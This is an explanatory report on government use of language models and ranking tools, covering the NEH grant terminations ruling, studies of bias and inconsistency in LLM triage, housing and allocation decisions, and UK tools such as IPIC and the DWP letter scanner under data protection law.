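
On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the termination of more than 1,400 grants was unlawful on three separate grounds: DOGE had no authority to end the grants, the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and McDonald testified that he had. But he could not explain why some grants were cancelled and others were not, and he had told Fox in an email that the decision was DOGE's. Congress gave authority over the grants to the chair and none to DOGE. The executive orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, and in a different case the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

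The government first argued that the case belonged in another court. Under the Tucker Act, people who want money from the government under a contract generally have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The government said that a dispute over cancelled grants was really a contract dispute, and cited two emergency orders the Supreme Court issued in 2025. McMahon answered that these plaintiffs were relying on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority, not on their grant agreements, and that they wanted the court to set aside the terminations rather than order payment.

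This part of the ruling may be the most open to challenge on appeal. In the second of those orders, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote and thought a district court probably lacked jurisdiction over similar grant terminations. McMahon distinguished that case because it did not involve the same kind of constitutional claims. If a higher court disagreed, the plaintiffs could lose even if no judge rejected the findings about DOGE and ChatGPT.

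The government also argued that it does not have to subsidise every viewpoint and that a new administration may change its priorities. McMahon accepted that an administration may lawfully change its priorities for future grants. But in the precedents the government cited, Congress had authorised the limits on funding. Here DOGE had taken back existing grants because of the views they seemed to express, using criteria that Congress never adopted.

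On equal protection, the government denied selecting grants by protected characteristics such as race, and said it was promoting merit and reducing waste. McMahon found that DOGE had never compared the merit of any projects. Fox had also searched the descriptions for terms such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay", and had agreed when ChatGPT labelled projects as DEI because of the race or sex of the people they studied.

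As McMahon understood it, the government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. In the quoted part of its brief, the government made the milder claim that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out context and inform the DEI explanations. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". This defence would have been stronger if someone had checked the answers, but neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT, and McMahon found no evidence of meaningful review. Because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, McMahon concluded that there was "no distinction to be drawn" between the government and ChatGPT.

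To prove that its staff review a model's recommendations, an agency could therefore start by recording the ones they reject. Reviewers might reject nothing because a list has no errors, but a list that labels Boston Pops recordings as DEI has at least one, which a careful review should catch. The VA could support its claim that it reviewed contracts carefully by publishing how many of the 2,000 flagged contracts its experts decided to keep, and why.

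The ruling does not prohibit agencies from using language models. DOGE would still have lacked authority if Fox had read every application in full, and accurate DEI labels would not have made the terminations constitutional. The ruling concerns the government's duties under the Constitution, whereas a company's liability for its AI agent depends on other areas of law.

### What the grantees got back

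McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices, tell the recipients about the ruling and not end the grants again on the same grounds. But the order did not require immediate payment. Recipients who want to enforce a right to the money may need to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims.

The ruling also came late for some grant recipients. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about the 1962 theft of antiquities from a temple. She says in her complaint that NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job. The grant was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment.

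DOGE decided to cancel the humanities grants, but NEH, whose acting chairman had tried to save some of them, is left to correct that decision and still has to administer the grants. PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) links to an earlier report that the administration had dismantled DOGE.

### Published code and sworn testimony

Lavingia posted a version of his VA code on GitHub in late March 2025, and says that Musk approved. This unusual openness let outside experts see that the script read only the opening pages of each contract and that its criteria were vague. Several contractors wrote to Lavingia to ask how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them. But the code could show only how a contract got onto the list, not how VA officials made the later decisions. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he spoke to the magazine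 *Fast Company* about his work.

Nobody at NEH or DOGE published the humanities prompt. When the court asked for the record behind the terminations, the government first produced 27 documents. None described how the grants were chosen, and none mentioned ChatGPT. The court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents, and lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath.

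This evidence changed the outcome on whether DOGE had authority. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained any of it, McMahon blocked the terminations on free speech grounds but found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. Once they had the emails and depositions, McMahon decided that question in their favour without a trial.

McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", so the depositions alone might not have been enough. Emails written at the time made that testimony hard to believe. Some other messages were lost because officials had used the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion. McMahon declined to penalise the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had enough evidence to win anyway. In a dispute with fewer surviving emails, the official whose name was on the letters might have looked like the decision-maker.

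The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry on the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), still states that McDonald cancelled the grants, relying on information from subordinates. McMahon had found in the judgment that Fox and Cavanaugh made the decision and that McDonald's signature was "a fig leaf".

Congress had no comparable evidence about the VA contracts. Senator King said the simplest thing would be for the department to send a list of the contracts it had cancelled. An accurate list would let outsiders measure how closely the cancellations followed the tool's recommendations. The VA could show who was accountable only if it had also recorded who made the final decision on each contract and what information that person had.

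## Language models allocating scarce hospital beds and housing

The VA said that its experts had reviewed the contracts its AI tool flagged, but outsiders could not tell how many contracts the experts had examined or how carefully. A simulation can measure both. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (2026), Arslan had a language model decide which disaster victims received a hospital bed, and measured how often separate auditors noticed unequal treatment. The auditors noticed about four in five unequal outcomes when they had enough capacity, but just over half when they had too little, mostly because they did not review the rest.

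An auditor also needs a standard of fairness to check decisions against, and a vague instruction like the distributor's does not supply one.

### One agent or nine

Arslan simulates triage, which means deciding who gets treated first when there is not enough care for everyone. Patients arrive over time and compete for 5 or 8 beds, which free up slowly. They come in pairs with the same medical severity and story, and differ only in one trait that should not matter, such as nationality, religion, body type or phone brand. If the two patients' final outcomes differ, Arslan counts the pair as biased.

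In the control version, one call to the model assesses the patient, allocates the bed and audits its own decision. In the other, four agents assess patients, three allocate beds and two audit the allocations. All of them use GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model. The auditors check each decision against five rules. For example, only medical severity may affect the decision, the stated rationale may not include invented facts, and the record must be complete enough to reconstruct what happened.

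Arslan also varied whether arrivals were steady or rising, whether there were more or fewer beds, and whether the auditors could review one case per time step or nearly all of them. Arslan ran each of the eight combinations 12 times with each version, for 192 episodes and 2,304 pairs of patients.

The single agent treated 79 of its 1,152 pairs unequally (6.9%), and the nine agents treated 70 of 1,152 unequally (6.1%). A gap this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.498). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 points in the single agent's favour to 2.8 points in favour of the nine, so dividing the work might still help or hurt a little.

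The two versions differed far more in how often they flagged decisions. When the single agent audited itself, it flagged well under 1% of its decisions under any of the five rules. The separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule. But flagging did not correct the outcomes. Arslan counts a pair as biased only if its final outcomes differ, so even in the flagged pairs one patient still fared worse than the other.

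### How much of the inequality is chance

Arslan attributes every unequal outcome to the trait that differs, because the two patients are otherwise identical. But a language model can give different answers to the same text, as the repeated Beer Games showed. Some pairs would probably have had different outcomes even if the patients had been identical, and Arslan did not run identical pairs to find out how many.

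In *EQUITRIAGE*, a larger study of emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) added invented names to real patient records from a Boston hospital. They wrote 9,346 of the cases in two versions, one with a woman and one with a man. Five models then assigned each patient one of five urgency levels. Changing the gender and name changed the urgency level in 9.9% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano and in 43.8% with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

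The researchers also removed the name, age and gender from every case. The two versions of a case should then read the same, so any remaining differences are probably random. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of pairs with different levels fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when the researchers ran identical cases twice. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.9%, so most of DeepSeek's differences seem to have had little to do with gender.

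DeepSeek was still biased, as the direction of the differences shows. When it could see the patient's gender, it gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man. With the details removed, the ratio was 1.00. Arslan reports how often the outcomes differed but not which nationalities or religions got worse outcomes, so it is hard to say how much of the 6% to 7% is bias.

### Cases the auditors never reviewed

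In the nine-agent version, 30.0% of the unequal outcomes went unrecorded because no allocator flagged them and no auditor caught them. This share was 18.4% when the auditors had enough capacity and 43.8% when they could review only one case per time step.

The overloaded auditors could have missed more because they reviewed fewer cases or because they reviewed them less well. Arslan calls these coverage and judgment, and measured them separately. Under overload, the auditors reviewed 65.6% of the unequal cases and caught the problem in 85.7% of those:

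0.656 × 0.857 = 0.562

They therefore caught 56.2% of the unequal outcomes. With enough capacity, they reviewed every case and caught 81.6%, so their judgment was no better when they had time. The small counts below are inferred from the percentages Arslan reports. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment.

| | Enough capacity | Overloaded | Overloaded, riskiest cases first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
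| Unequal pairs | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Reviewed | 38 (100%) | 21 (65.6%) | 22 (91.7%) |
| Caught | 31 (81.6%) | 18 (56.2%) | 19 (79.2%) |
| Missed | 7 (18.4%) | 14 (43.8%) | 5 (20.8%) |

Of the 14 pairs that the overloaded auditors missed, 11 never reached them and only 3 got past a review.

The drop in coverage follows almost directly from the design, since a cap on reviews leaves some cases unreviewed. The finding about judgment is less obvious, but it rests on only 21 reviewed cases. With so few, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%, so a moderate decline would have gone unnoticed.

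This result may also not apply to people. Arslan had expected judgment to get worse under load because research on human auditors had found that it did under time pressure. But each audit in the simulation is a separate call to the model, so a long queue puts no time pressure on the model. Overworked human reviewers at a hospital or benefits office could check a smaller share of decisions and also judge them less well. Both were probably risks at the VA, where one employee had a few hours to justify keeping a service.

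Arslan also doesn't report how many fair decisions the auditors flagged, and gives only the range of flag rates across the five rules, not the rate for the rule against discrimination. These figures matter because an auditor that flagged 62% of all decisions at random would catch about 62% of the biased ones by luck. In a real hospital, someone would have to deal with every flag, and too many would cause approval fatigue.

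### Reviewing the riskiest cases first

The overloaded auditors had reviewed cases in order of arrival. Arslan reran the same 48 episodes with the same limit on reviews, but moved a decision to the front of the queue if it ended in a denial or its written rationale mentioned a protected trait such as religion.

Coverage rose from 65.6% to 91.7%, a difference that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (p = 0.028). The share of unequal outcomes that the auditors caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). The rerun also produced 24 unequal pairs instead of 32 from the same simulated patients, which is another sign of how much chance affects these outcomes.

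The new order required no extra reviews, so it is worth trying elsewhere, but each of its criteria has a weakness. A rationale can leave out the trait that influenced the decision, just as the buying agents often left out list order. Putting denials first helps only if denials are fairly rare. If 200 people apply for eight places, nearly every decision is a denial, so the order of the queue barely changes.

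A reviewer could also start with the cases that leave the most room for discretion. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 emergency scenarios in two languages, varying religious appearance, gender and race. All 11 models showed almost no bias in the six scenarios that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation. All of the substantial bias came from the other nine, which lacked clear signs of a threat. If hospital triage follows the same pattern, auditors should spend less time on patients who obviously need a bed and more on borderline cases.

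Arslan acknowledges that the work is one person's study of one model in one simulation and has not yet been replicated. Newer models may be more or less biased than the one tested. The distinction between coverage and judgment is still useful, because an organisation can measure both in its own system. A claim that people review an agent's decisions means little unless it includes the share of decisions they actually open.

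### Ranking homeless households

Arslan's auditors had a clear rule, that only medical severity should count, but there is no such simple measure for allocating housing to homeless people. Many American communities use a questionnaire to score each household's vulnerability and give priority to the most vulnerable. Caseworkers use the score but can depart from it.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the ranking. They used questionnaires that 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people had completed in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The data was confidential, so the researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers.

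A model compared two households at a time and chose which should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term placement with support, and which should get emergency shelter. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so the researchers sampled 40% of them, which still meant about 97,000 comparisons for the families. They combined the results with an algorithm called Rank Centrality, which works like a random walk that keeps moving from a household to one that was chosen over it. The households where the walk spends the most time rank highest.

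The researchers ran the whole process twice with each model and compared the two rankings. In this table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Correlation between two runs | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

When DeepSeek ranked young people twice, a person's place in the first ranking barely predicted their place in the second. The answers that seemed to drive the rankings also changed between runs. For example, sleeping in a car slightly raised a single adult's place in one Llama ranking and slightly lowered it in the other. Some missing answers were among the most influential, whether the person had declined to reply or nobody had recorded the reply.

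Neither model's choices correlated strongly with the official vulnerability scores (correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.22). These low correlations don't necessarily mean the models chose badly, because the prompt asked which household to "prioritize" without saying that the most vulnerable should come first. A model could reasonably have preferred households that would benefit more. But no principle for choosing households would explain inconsistent answers from the same model.

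### Contradictions and instability

The runs disagreed partly because each sampled a different 40% of the pairs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues returned to the problem in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) and distinguished two faults that a ranking can have.

A model can contradict itself within a run. If it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, no ranking can respect all three choices. The researchers count these circular triads and calculate a coefficient of consistency:

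ζ = 1 − (number of circular triads) / (largest possible number)

Five households form ten triads, of which at most five can be circular, so two circular triads give a ζ of 0.6. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would make about a quarter of all triads circular, and with many households ζ would be close to 0. If a household is in many circular triads, its place in the ranking depends on how the algorithm breaks them.

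A ranking can also change from one run to the next. Someone who shuffled the households at random before each run, then answered every question according to that order, would never contradict themselves within a run but would produce a new ranking each time. Testing for contradictions therefore does not show whether rankings change between runs, or vice versa.

The researchers tested three small models on the St. Louis data and on data on emergency patients. Llama's answers contradicted each other least on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs on all four, but its answers contradicted each other more than the other models' did on three of them. An agency that tested only one kind of consistency could pick the model that is worst on the other.

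The follow-up also shows that more comparisons make rankings more stable even if the model's judgments get no better. In an artificial example with 30 items, agreement between runs rose from about 0.55 with a sampled fifth of the pairs, or about six comparisons per item, to 1 with all of them. However, sampling is unlikely to explain most of the instability in the earlier study, because each young person in St. Louis took part in about 220 comparisons and DeepSeek's two rankings still had a correlation of only 0.03. The individual judgments must have been very noisy or depended on something irrelevant, such as which household the prompt listed first.

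An agency could use the instability in the model's rankings to decide which households a caseworker should review. If it ran the ranking ten times, some households would come near the top or the bottom every time, while others would change rank from run to run. Those whose rank changed would be good candidates for review.

### The principles that models choose

Larger models have shown more consistent preferences on simpler housing questions. *Street-Level AI* also tested eight models on ten pairs of households from earlier published research, asking each model each question ten times. When the models saw only a prediction of whether each household would become homeless again, all but GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently favoured the household with the lower risk, whereas American policy favours the most vulnerable. When the models saw the households' circumstances without a prediction, they usually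 repeated their choice for a given pair but followed different principles on different pairs.

Shi and colleagues gave their models a more explicit objective. Each model played the mayor of a small town and had to hand out paid jobs "fairly and efficiently". After every round it received updated figures for inequality and return on cost. Even so, 15 of the 20 models scored lower than random assignment on the product of equality and return.

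Some models did badly because they gave more weight to the test scores they received at the start for all 12 recipients than to the returns those recipients went on to produce. Grok 4's allocations had a correlation of 0.88 with the scores and only 0.26 with actual returns. The allocations of DeepSeek-V3, which ranked first, correlated more closely with returns (0.76) than with scores (0.56). If a public body used a model like Grok 4, an applicant's first assessment might outweigh everything that happened afterwards.

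*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested how language models chose between two patients who needed the same kidney. One had never harmed their own health, and the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped. Among human participants in an earlier study, 67.6% gave the kidney to the first patient. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time, and models without it 24.7%. Most of the models' other answers left the choice to chance.

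The models rated the second patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against people's 4.42. But the models judged it much more unfair than people did to let that behaviour decide who got the kidney. The researchers do not treat this as a mistake, since ethicists disagree on the question, and many hospitals might prefer the models' judgement. Even so, a model may agree with a clinician's assessment of a patient and then recommend something the clinician did not expect.

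A preference for the greatest total benefit might explain much of this. In the kidney scenarios, the two patients would benefit equally from the transplant, so a model with this preference would have no reason to favour either. In the job and housing experiments, the expected returns differed, and the models mostly favoured the higher return. But the pattern has exceptions that a buyer could not easily predict. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial but favoured the non-smoker in 85% of hip replacement trials, possibly because smoking complicates recovery from hip surgery. A hospital that had tested the model only on kidney cases would have expected it to choose at random for hip replacements too.

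### An instruction to be brief

Shi and colleagues set the strictest output limit in their experiment with an instruction to explain each choice in "only one short sentence", and they changed nothing else. Higher equality scores again mean more equal shares.

| Model | Equality, no limit | Equality, one sentence | Return, no limit | Return, one sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
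| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 47.6 | 58.7 |
| Hunyuan TurboS | 0.45 | 0.26 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.38 | 46.8 | 62.6 |
| o3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 44.3 | 49.7 |

DeepSeek-V3's equality score of 0.59 is about what would result if seven of the 12 recipients shared all the jobs equally. A score of 0.42 is about what would result if only five did. The instruction does not mention fairness, efficiency or the recipients, yet it has roughly the same effect on the distribution as reducing the number of people who get jobs from seven to five.

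The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that models become more utilitarian when they think less. Equality fell in eight of the nine models they tested, but returns rose in only five. Hunyuan TurboS became both less equal and less efficient. A shorter answer also may not mean that a model thought less. o3's average output stayed at about 365 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), but its allocations still became somewhat less equal, so the wording of the instruction may have affected its priorities directly. The researchers give no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes could be noise.

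The kidney experiments point in a similar direction, since the models with extended reasoning were more likely to leave the choice to chance. In emergency triage, however, step-by-step reasoning made the results worse. When Young and Matthews asked for it, the share of pairs with different urgency levels rose in four of the five models, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 it rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. All five models also agreed less with the levels that nurses had assigned. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement fell from 0.60 to 0.01, where 0 means no better than chance. A drop this large suggests that the researchers' software may have misread the longer answers, but Young and Matthews treat it as a real failure of the model.

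Organisations therefore shouldn't assume that either short or long answers are fairer. In practice, they rarely think of answer length as policy. An engineer might add a one-sentence limit to reduce costs or fit the answer on a screen, and the person accountable for the waiting list might never hear about it. The prompt in *Street-Level AI* already included an instruction to output only the two household numbers. Replaying old cases with and without the length limit would show whether it changes who gets served, if the decision log includes the full instructions.

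### Inconsistent people

People are inconsistent at these tasks too. In the pirate treasure experiment by Han and colleagues, people called their share acceptable 73% of the time, but when asked whether they would rather swap with another pirate, they chose to keep it only 31% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra was much more consistent, at 30% and 26%, but it called its share acceptable far less often than people did. Participants judged their own shares, so the study does not show how people or models would divide things among others. But a model negotiating on someone's behalf might reject a share that the person would have accepted.

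In the study that supplied the ten housing pairs, 458 members of the public made the same choices as the models. They too lacked a consistent principle when they saw only the households' circumstances. When they were shown predictions of future homelessness, two groups emerged, one favouring the vulnerable and the other favouring good outcomes. The predictions also pushed some undecided people towards favouring outcomes. A model's ranking might sway a caseworker in the same way.

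Caseworkers in St. Louis did not follow the official scores closely either. Pokharel and colleagues calculated how often the score ranked a household that had received intensive help above one that had not. Random ranking would do so 50% of the time. The official score did so about 69% of the time for single adults, 53% for families and 51% for young people. Llama's rankings reached 62% for single adults and were no better than the official scores for the other groups. Much depended on which homes were available that day, and caseworkers learn things about a family that no questionnaire records, so these figures do not mean that they chose at random. The researchers could not ask the same caseworkers to decide the same cases again, so nobody knows whether they would have been more consistent than the models.

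Scale is a stronger reason for caution. One caseworker's odd idea about people who sleep in cars affects that caseworker's clients, and a colleague may notice it. If a city ranks everyone with one model, the same oddity affects every applicant. Han and colleagues make the related point that if many organisations use models that apply the same strict standard of fairness, a person turned down by one may be turned down by all of them.

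## Ranking people's cases in UK government, and the right to an explanation

The British government uses software to rank the cases of real people. In the St. Louis study, the researchers used old questionnaires, so no household lost a home because of a model's ranking. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called IPIC to choose which migrants its staff should consider next for enforcement. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, uses a language model to pick out letters from claimants who may need urgent help. Staff in both departments make the final decision, and the people concerned have mostly not been told about the software. Their right to an explanation depends largely on how much the staff contribute to the decision, which outsiders can't see.

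### How IPIC picks a case

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a Home Office tool that lists cases in order of priority and recommends a next action for each. It is not an AI agent, and the Home Office says it is not a trained model either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, quotes the department's description in its *Decision notice* (2024). IPIC consists of "business rules", each of which includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. A rule applies to the widest possible pool of records, and managers can then narrow the results to suit their priorities. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation, and must enter an accepted action in the main casework system before it takes effect.

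The real rules are secret, but an invented example might include people who have lost their appeals and missed two reporting appointments, exclude anyone with an open application, and put the oldest cases first.

Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making information requests and complained to the regulator before the Home Office released part of its documentation. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, IPIC uses records of people's detention, health and vulnerabilities, and data from the GPS tags that some people wear on immigration bail. The group's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* also lists nationality, criminal convictions and "associations data", which links a person to others who have had dealings with the criminal justice system. Managers can filter cases by ten criteria, such as location. They can also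 filter by nationality, which may be sensitive for the Home Office because in 2020, under threat of litigation, it withdrew a visa-sorting algorithm that treated nationalities differently.

The International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* reports that IPIC manages the cases of roughly 41,000 people facing potential removal. It calls the system AI-powered, which does not match the Home Office's description. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), still listed IPIC among the tools "being trialled or used".

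Privacy International says IPIC's recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal and the denial of services, and it found references to bail conditions and deportations in the training materials. The Home Office told the ICO that it does not use the tool for decisions to impose removal directions or set bail conditions. It says IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, and the ICO agreed. Both accounts could be accurate, since a tool can put a review of someone's bail conditions at the top of an official's list without recommending what the conditions should be. A rule that the person has never seen may still bring that review months earlier than it would for someone in a similar position, who hasn't seen the rule either.

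In enforcement, a high rank usually harms the person ranked. The Home Office worries that people who knew the criteria would arrange to be "extremely low priority". But a low rank can also harm someone who wants the department to finish their case.

### Rejecting takes more work than accepting

Officials have to explain in writing why they reject one of IPIC's recommendations, but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they discourage proper scrutiny.

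Suppose an official has 60 recommendations to review, of which 12 are wrong. If a proper check takes five minutes and writing a reason for a rejection takes four, checking them all takes five hours and explaining the 12 rejections takes another 48 minutes. Accepting everything after a glance might take half an hour. The main temptation is to skip the checks, because that saves more time than avoiding the written reasons.

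Having to justify a rejection probably matters more in doubtful cases. An official who is still unsure after five minutes can accept and finish immediately, or spend four more minutes defending a rejection that a manager may read. Many officials would accept, even without much faith in the tool. The design can therefore encourage automation bias even in people who would say that they check everything.

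Under this design, the Home Office can study its officials' reasons for rejecting recommendations, but it cannot tell from the records whether they accepted one after careful thought or after a glance. The department also checks its data and rules every year by taking a random sample from a feature or rule. This could expose a faulty rule, but it would not show whether officials had read the cases.

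In reply to such criticism, the Home Office says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also says a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. The ICO accepted this account, partly on the evidence of the user guides. Asking officials for reasons can also be useful, since it can show which rules need fixing and deter them from passing over difficult cases.

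But user guides only show what the department tells its staff to do. Privacy International's published evidence is similarly limited because it comes from guidance and screen design. It shows a pressure to accept, but not how often officials gave in to it. Even a high acceptance rate would be ambiguous, since it could result from either good rules or careless reviewers.

A randomised test could separate the two. The Home Office could take 400 cases where IPIC had recommended an action and hide the recommendation in a randomly chosen half. If officials chose that action in 190 of the 200 cases where they saw the recommendation, and in 140 of the 200 where they did not, seeing it changed about 50 decisions. It would take less work to ask officials for a written reason for a random tenth of acceptances as well.

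Records of rejected recommendations, which the US government lacked in the humanities grants case, could also help the Home Office. It should have a written reason for each one its officials turned down, and could publish the totals without revealing the rules.

### Letters from vulnerable claimants

The DWP's tool reads "whitemail", letters not written on one of the department's forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official transparency record published in November 2025, describes two live systems that together scan about 25,000 documents a day.

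Software converts each scanned letter to text, including handwriting, and removes personal details. It then passes the text to BART, an old language model from Facebook's AI researchers that has about 406 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The software turns each of eight themes into a statement, which might be "this letter is about self-harm", and this version of BART estimates the probability that the statement follows from the letter. If the probability passes a threshold, the letter goes on a daily list under one of the themes. An analytics team assesses the list and sends cases to the relevant staff, who can open the original letter and decide whether to act. The other letters go to a second system that sorts them by subject, such as a change of address.

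The theme, which the DWP describes as the rationale for flagging a claimant, is only a label. A caseworker who sees the theme "suicide" cannot tell from it which sentence in the letter caused the flag.

The main danger for these claimants is being passed over, and the department's testing gives little idea of how often that happens. Before launch, the developers tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, and it classified them without failure. Staff then reviewed its output every day and adjusted the thresholds. Reviewing flagged letters helps staff find false alarms, but not the letters the scanner missed.

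Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of the day's 25,000 letters come from people who need urgent help. The scanner flags 90% of these letters and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Need urgent help | Do not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 225 | 495 | 720 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 24,255 | 24,280 |

Fewer than a third of the flagged letters are urgent, so staff would want to raise the threshold. This would shorten the list, but the system would then miss more than the current 25 urgent letters. Nobody is counting the missed letters, and doing so would mean reading a sample of unflagged letters, of which about one in 1,000 is urgent. Arslan's overloaded auditors had a similar problem with cases they never opened.

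The harm may be small in practice. The DWP says the scanner supplements its existing casework without replacing any of it, so a letter the scanner misses should still reach a caseworker as quickly as before. Those letters could be delayed if staff began to assume that unflagged letters can wait, which would also be automation bias.

The department does not tell claimants that the tool scans their letters, according to a report relayed by The Independent. The report quotes an internal impact assessment that says claimants "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". The transparency record is public, but few claimants would know to look for it. The record lists appeals as "N/A", on the grounds that the output does not affect anyone's benefit payments. That is a fair answer about payments, but someone at risk of suicide may care more about how soon the department replies.

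The record also describes the daily report as anonymised, although each entry has a number that staff use to trace the sender. Under data protection law, information that an organisation can link to a person in this way is still personal data.

### When a ranking counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

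An organisation can avoid all of this by arguing that its software only makes recommendations. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency would not reveal how it had weighted the applicant's data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the agency would not owe one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

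The ruling applies less directly to a tool like IPIC. The Home Office both runs the tool and reviews its recommendations, so it could explain the whole process if it chose to. But the court's point about heavy reliance does not depend on two organisations being involved. If officials followed nearly every recommendation to detain someone, a lawyer in an EU country could argue that the recommendation was the decision. A high acceptance rate would support that argument, though the randomised test described above would be better evidence.

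A second tool in the same department is more like SCHUFA's score. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool helps officials decide whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Privacy International, it can generate a "harm score" that sets the minimum time before the person can move to a device not fitted to the body. If so, an official may review the tag every quarter without having chosen that minimum.

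No official looks at the cases IPIC never puts forward, so the choice to leave those people alone is entirely automated. Most would be glad to be left alone, but a person whose case nobody takes up may spend longer in uncertainty. It is unclear whether a court would treat a place in a queue as a decision, or how long a delay would have to be to count as a significant effect.

### What an explanation must contain

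The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not, because the customer could not understand it.

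For the invented immigration rule, such an explanation might be: "Your case came up because you missed two appointments. It would not have come up if you had missed only one." The organisation can easily produce this because people wrote the rule and can read it. With a language model, it would have to rerun the case with one fact changed, as the researchers did with buying agents and loan applications. The model's stated reasons would meet the court's standard only if they matched what it had actually done.

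With IPIC, the obstacle to an explanation is secrecy. The Home Office argues that people could use the criteria to avoid enforcement. The person who requested the documents replied that people could do this only if they knew each factor's weight and could control the factors. That is right about age and nationality, which people can't change to suit a rule. It is less convincing about conduct, which people can control, though if they learned that missed appointments raised their priority, many would presumably attend. The Home Office's better argument is that disclosing the filters could reveal which groups it plans to target next.

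The ICO read the redacted material in full and let the department withhold it. Its decision concerned freedom of information, where disclosure is to the whole world. A person asking about their own case needs much less, and telling them which facts counted would not expose a coming operation. In the Austrian case, the court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

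### The UK's new rules

Both rulings came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may take them into account but are not bound by them. In February 2026, new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

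The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Requiring meaningful involvement should stop organisations from avoiding the rules by having someone click a button. If an official really considers an IPIC recommendation, the migrant has no special right to contest it as an automated decision, though they can challenge an unlawful detention or removal in other ways. If the official only clicks "accept", the safeguards apply, and the tighter limits may too, because IPIC uses health data. The migrant needs evidence about the review to know which case applies, and the Home Office holds that evidence.

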